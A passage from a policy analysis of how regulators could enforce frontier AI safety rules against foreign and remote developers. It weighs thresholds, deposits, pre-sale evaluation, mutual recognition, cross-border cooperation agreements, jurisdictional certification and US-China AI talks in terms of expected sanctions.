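Abiri's third point is the most persuasive. He divides the dangers by period: cyberattacks and mass disinformation soon, biological weapons within reach of small groups later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A country that drops its safeguards to stay ahead is exposed to all of these through its own models, which its adversaries can use, copy or steal. If its rival does the same, neither gains a lasting lead. Abiri does not show that one country's rules would make the other slow down, so his argument supports safeguards that cause little delay better than a long pause.

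The delay from inexpensive safeguards can be estimated. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed closed models by 93 days. A 30-day government review before every release would use up about a third of that lead if Chinese developers faced no similar delay and American developers did nothing useful while they waited. American developers could, however, keep training their next model during the review. A duty to guard model weights would more likely lengthen the lead, since a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to spend 93 days catching up.

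## Proposals for making enforcement more even

The remedies people favor depend on whom they expect regulators to pursue. Those who expect officials to target local firms would exempt small companies and push officials towards the most dangerous ones. Those who trust a regulator's leverage would give it stronger threats to use against foreign companies, while critics who suspect bias want guarantees against discrimination. A law can narrow the gap between local and foreign developers by asking less of local ones. For frontier safety, it matters more whether a proposal raises the expected sanction, p × L, for a distant frontier developer, one with little or nothing within the regulator's reach.

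### Exemptions and published priorities

A size threshold is the most direct response to the complaint of small local firms. California's SB 53 keeps its heaviest duties for developers above both a computing and a revenue threshold, so it places little burden on a Californian start-up. A threshold has no direct effect on foreign developers, but it may free some staff to pursue them. Suppose an office has 400 staff-months a year, each local case takes five, and a threshold cuts the number of local offenders from 80 to 20. Local cases would then take 100 staff-months instead of 400, leaving time for seven foreign cases of 40 staff-months each, though these may still end in unpaid fines.

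A computing threshold can also exempt developers it should cover. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 already falls below the EU's threshold. Ansari cites research on four ways to get a highly capable model without crossing such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging an already trained model, and using more computing power on each answer. Revenue is harder to disguise, but the regulator has to obtain the figure, and 4chan refused to give Ofcom its revenue. Thresholds work better as a first screen, with the regulator also able to designate dangerous models that fall below them.

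A regulator could also publish a rule for choosing cases. It might rank them by how many people are at risk and how badly, ignoring where the company is based and how difficult the case would be. In the earlier example, the office would then choose the foreign case over the local one, because far more harm is at stake. The rule raises p for distant developers, but in that example a year of foreign cases prevented somewhat less harm than a year of local ones. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if the foreign cases also deter other distant developers, which is doubtful when they can ignore the fine.

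The strongest objection to a published rule for ranking inspections is that low-ranked companies learn they won't be inspected. Reserving a tenth of staff time for random inspections would partly address this, and would also provide the missing data on how often companies break the law.

A regulator could publish enforcement figures by type of developer at very little cost. Each year it would state how many requests, investigations and fines went to local firms, established foreign firms, remote sellers and absent developers, and how much money it collected from each group. The European Commission currently says only that its August 2026 requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Publishing these figures would not penalize any company, but it would let a parliament notice that an office never pursues remote sellers. The figures could also mislead. If most fines fell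 on American companies, the US government would cite them as proof of discrimination, even if most frontier developers were American.

### Liability, deposits and evaluation before sale

Another weakness is that the regulator often has no assets to seize from a foreign developer. An authorised representative under the EU AI Act mainly keeps documents and answers questions. Lawmakers could make the representative pay any fines the developer doesn't. The representative would then presumably demand a bank guarantee and check the developer's compliance before agreeing to represent it. Alternatively, the law could require a deposit before a developer enters the market. OpenAI gave a similar guarantee of €15 million in Rome while it fought the Italian privacy regulator's fine.

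The remote seller from the earlier example has no European assets, has €30 million at stake in the EU market and faces a maximum fine of €15 million. It thinks refusing to pay carries a 10% risk of exclusion. In the table, the regulator is assumed to act against half of all offenders.

| Rule | Most the remote seller can lose | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Representative without liability | €3 million | €1.5 million |
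| Deposit of €5 million | €8 million | €4 million |
| Representative liable for the whole fine | €15 million | €7.5 million |
| No sales without a safety evaluation | €30 million | €30 million |

If the required tests cost €2 million, the company skips them under the first rule and runs them under the other three. These measures raise the expected sanction for a foreign developer if it wants to sell in Europe. A developer that publishes open weights from abroad and has no European customers will not appoint a representative or pay a deposit, and its expected sanction stays at zero.

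Making representatives liable and requiring deposits also favour large companies. When European privacy regulators suggested that representatives might be liable, few firms offered the service, and those willing to take on an unknown foreign start-up would charge it heavily. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, already have European subsidiaries. A flat €15 million deposit would cost €1.2 million a year at an 8% cost of capital, more than the turnover of a start-up that earns €1 million. A deposit of 3% of turnover would cost the same start-up €2,400 a year. The law could require a deposit based on turnover from any developer without enough assets within regulators' reach, including local ones, which would make the rule harder to call protectionist.

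The one advantage of insurance over a deposit is that an insurer could insist on inspecting a developer's laboratory in its home state, where a foreign regulator can't go. But if the insurer pays the fine, the developer bears it only through a higher premium, so how well the fine deters violations depends on how good the insurer's inspections are.

Evaluation before sale is the strongest of these measures because the regulator no longer has to prove a breach or collect a penalty. The developer has to provide evidence, and app stores and cloud companies can refuse models that lack approval. Connecticut is trying a related but more cautious approach. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed a law in June creating a pilot in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety objectives. The paper argues for independent certification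 but accepts that a certificate changes little unless markets and policy give it force.

Mandatory evaluation could cut a country off from useful models. A €2 million evaluation keeps out every developer that expects to earn less than that in the country, which in a small market could be most of them. This would affect Britain and South Korea sooner than the EU. Delay is also a problem. The Commission's AI Office had 38 people working on safety in July 2026, or 456 staff-months a year. That would allow fewer than five staff-months for each of the 95 notable models of 2025, even if they did nothing else.

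### Equal treatment and recognition of home-state oversight

An equal-treatment duty would allow a court to annul a foreign developer's fine if the regulator had let off a comparable local offender. Trade law already contains a weaker version, under which governments may restrict imports to protect life or health, but not through arbitrary discrimination or a "disguised restriction on international trade".

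Such a duty would lower the expected sanction for established foreign developers if regulators are biased against them, but would do nothing about distant ones. The EU also has too few frontier developers for a court to make the necessary comparison. The duty would still give well-funded companies another ground for appeal. In the earlier example of a contested €1.2 billion fine, two more years in court would cut the expected loss in today's money from about €567 million to €486 million.

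Under mutual recognition, the European Commission would treat a developer's compliance with California's SB 53 as compliance with the matching duties in the EU AI Act, and California might do the same in return. Companies would avoid duplicate audits, and the Commission could spend its time on developers from countries with no comparable law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, includes mutual recognition among the conditions for one of its top ratings.

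Whether mutual recognition helps safety depends on the penalties in the home state. The American developer in the earlier example faced an expected loss of €120 million from the Commission and €0.5 million from California if it skipped its tests. If the Commission left the matter to California, only the €0.5 million would remain. With a 50% chance of a sanction, California would need a penalty of about €240 million to restore the incentive to test, but its law allows $1 million per violation. Until home states can impose comparable losses, mutual recognition would mostly lower the expected sanction for the developers that matter most.

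Officials would also struggle to agree on which foreign rules are equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define general-purpose AI, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold.

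### Cooperation agreements on the antitrust model

A regulator can ask a developer's home state for help instead of deferring to it. Antitrust authorities have done this for decades, under agreements that mostly follow one signed by the EU and the United States in 1991. Suppose the EU and California had such an agreement for AI, and a Californian developer hid an incident that harmed Europeans. The Commission would notify Californian officials of its case. They would share what they knew and might interview the company's staff on the Commission's behalf. The two sides would coordinate their investigations, but each would impose its own sanctions. The Commission could also ask California to bring the case itself, which antitrust lawyers call positive comity.

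Cooperation should raise p by giving the regulator better evidence. It also saves staff time, and the two effects could lead the regulator to pick the foreign case in the earlier example, where the choice was close. Cooperation does not change L for a developer with nothing in Europe, because the agreements don't cover collecting fines.

Data protection authorities often cooperate little across borders without such agreements. Kastlová's *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation* (2025), a second study for the European Data Protection Board, surveyed 18 authorities in Europe and in countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate. Half had cooperated formally with an authority outside the European Economic Area (EEA) once or not at all in five years. None reported a binding bilateral agreement, and none had used a toolbox that the board published in 2022 to help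 them cooperate. Britain and Canada, however, jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe.

The legal obstacles vary by country. France's privacy regulator can help a foreign authority investigate only if the foreign ministry has concluded a binding agreement. Switzerland's needs a promise of the same help in return, and Canada's can share information only about conduct very similar to a breach of Canadian law. About a third of the authorities wanted help enforcing decisions against companies abroad.

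Kastlová recommends agreements modeled on those used in antitrust, a secure platform for sharing complaints and evidence, and standard terms for joint investigations. To make fines collectable, governments would also have to negotiate treaties under which each country enforces the other's decisions as it does its own. Kastlová regards this as a long-term goal and suggests starting with the delivery of decisions. This step alone would have helped Greece and Italy in their cases against Clearview AI.

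The antitrust agreements also have weaknesses. Help is voluntary, each side may put its national interests first, and positive comity works only if the conduct is illegal in both places. Most let the parties share only non-confidential information. In 2020, Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States adopted a model agreement that covers searches and witness statements, but Kastlová found no public report that any of them had concluded an agreement based on it.

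When authorities share confidential information, it is usually because the company has allowed it. Companies that want quick approval of a merger in several countries sign waivers that let the authorities exchange their information. A developer waiting for permission to sell a model in several markets has a similar incentive, but one under investigation does not. Waivers should therefore be more useful for evaluating models before sale than for punishing developers.

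A state that signs such an agreement spends staff time on cases that mainly benefit foreigners and gives up some control over its companies' secrets. If it agrees to collect foreign fines, its courts must also drop a very old rule against doing so. The strongest objection is that the governments willing to do this are rarely the home states of the leading developers. The US government calls European fines extortion, and Chinese law limits what foreign investigators can obtain. Some help is possible without a change of policy. The US Federal Trade Commission can help only if American law prohibits much the same conduct, so it might assist over false safety claims but probably not over a skipped test. US state agencies can make their own non-binding arrangements, as California's privacy regulator has done through a declaration of cooperation with its French counterpart.

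### Certifying whole jurisdictions

The most ambitious proposal puts pressure on the developer's home state. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as aviation bodies audit national regulators and not individual airlines. It would work like this:

1. A group of states founds the organisation. According to Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a few major players would be enough to start.
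2. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards. These might require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, for the companies that train them and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
3. Each state puts the standards into its own law and enforces them against its own developers. A state without the expertise can ask the organisation to inspect companies for it, but still imposes the penalties itself.
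4. The organisation audits each state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the states that pass.
5. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting chips to those states.

In the basic version of jurisdictional certification, each state decides whether to impose the trade limits. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) also describes a strong version, in which a state must write the limits into its law before it can be certified. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, so governments tend to leave it to others. Under the strong version, the limits apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them.

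The model has precedents. The United States can ban a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't meet international aviation standards, and ports can turn away ships from countries that don't meet maritime standards. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and the share of assessed countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

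Of these proposals, certification would raise the expected sanction for a foreign developer the most. If a company has €30 million at stake in each of 20 certified countries, exclusion from one costs it €30 million, but it loses €600 million if its home state loses certification. Its government would also have a reason to enforce the rules at home, to protect the whole industry's exports. The licences would cover training as well as sale, and a threshold of 10^24 operations would include Kimi K2.5.

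Open-weight models are again the weak point. The import ban would stop a German company from selling a product built on an uncertified model, but it would not stop a hobbyist from downloading the model. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than goods. Chips are easier to control, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates export controls on them as the most fully implemented hardware-based enforcement mechanism. In January 2025, the United States extended its controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models in a short-lived rule, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). So far it has used these controls against countries it distrusts, whatever their safety laws.

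Certified states could no longer set rules weaker than the minimum or buy AI from anyone they like, and they would have to accept foreign auditors. Because countries with leading developers would worry about their secrets, the proposal leaves inspections of those companies to their own regulators. The plan does not cover military AI.

The strongest objection is that the trade limits could hurt the wrong countries. The United States and China accounted for 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford's list for 2025. If neither joined, members would ban most of the best models from their markets. If only the United States joined, China could retaliate and offer free models to everyone outside the group. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as already courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Trager and colleagues concede that the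 great powers' interests diverge, and that a major market's departure could reduce the strong version to the basic one, "if it survived at all". No government appears to have founded such an organisation.

### Talks between the United States and China

Any certification scheme that covered most frontier developers would need both the US and China to take part. The two governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in New York, in exchanges that China Daily called candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit,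 US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed an incident channel at their Washington summit a few days later. They also set up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The White House said they had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

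The November meeting in Shenzhen produced little more. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

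None of this lets either country sanction the other's developers, so L does not change. An incident channel might raise p slightly in the home state. If US officials told Chinese officials that a Chinese model had broken into an American company's network, the Chinese officials could act against the developer. Regulators in Brussels or Seoul might not be told.

Each government also has a good reason to withhold information, because an incident report can reveal how capable its models are and where they fail. Former American officials defended the talks in July because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is unlikely to make Beijing more candid. By late November, new American restrictions on AI chips were among the strains on the relationship, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Certification would require Washington to tie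 those restrictions to safety standards that China had helped to write.
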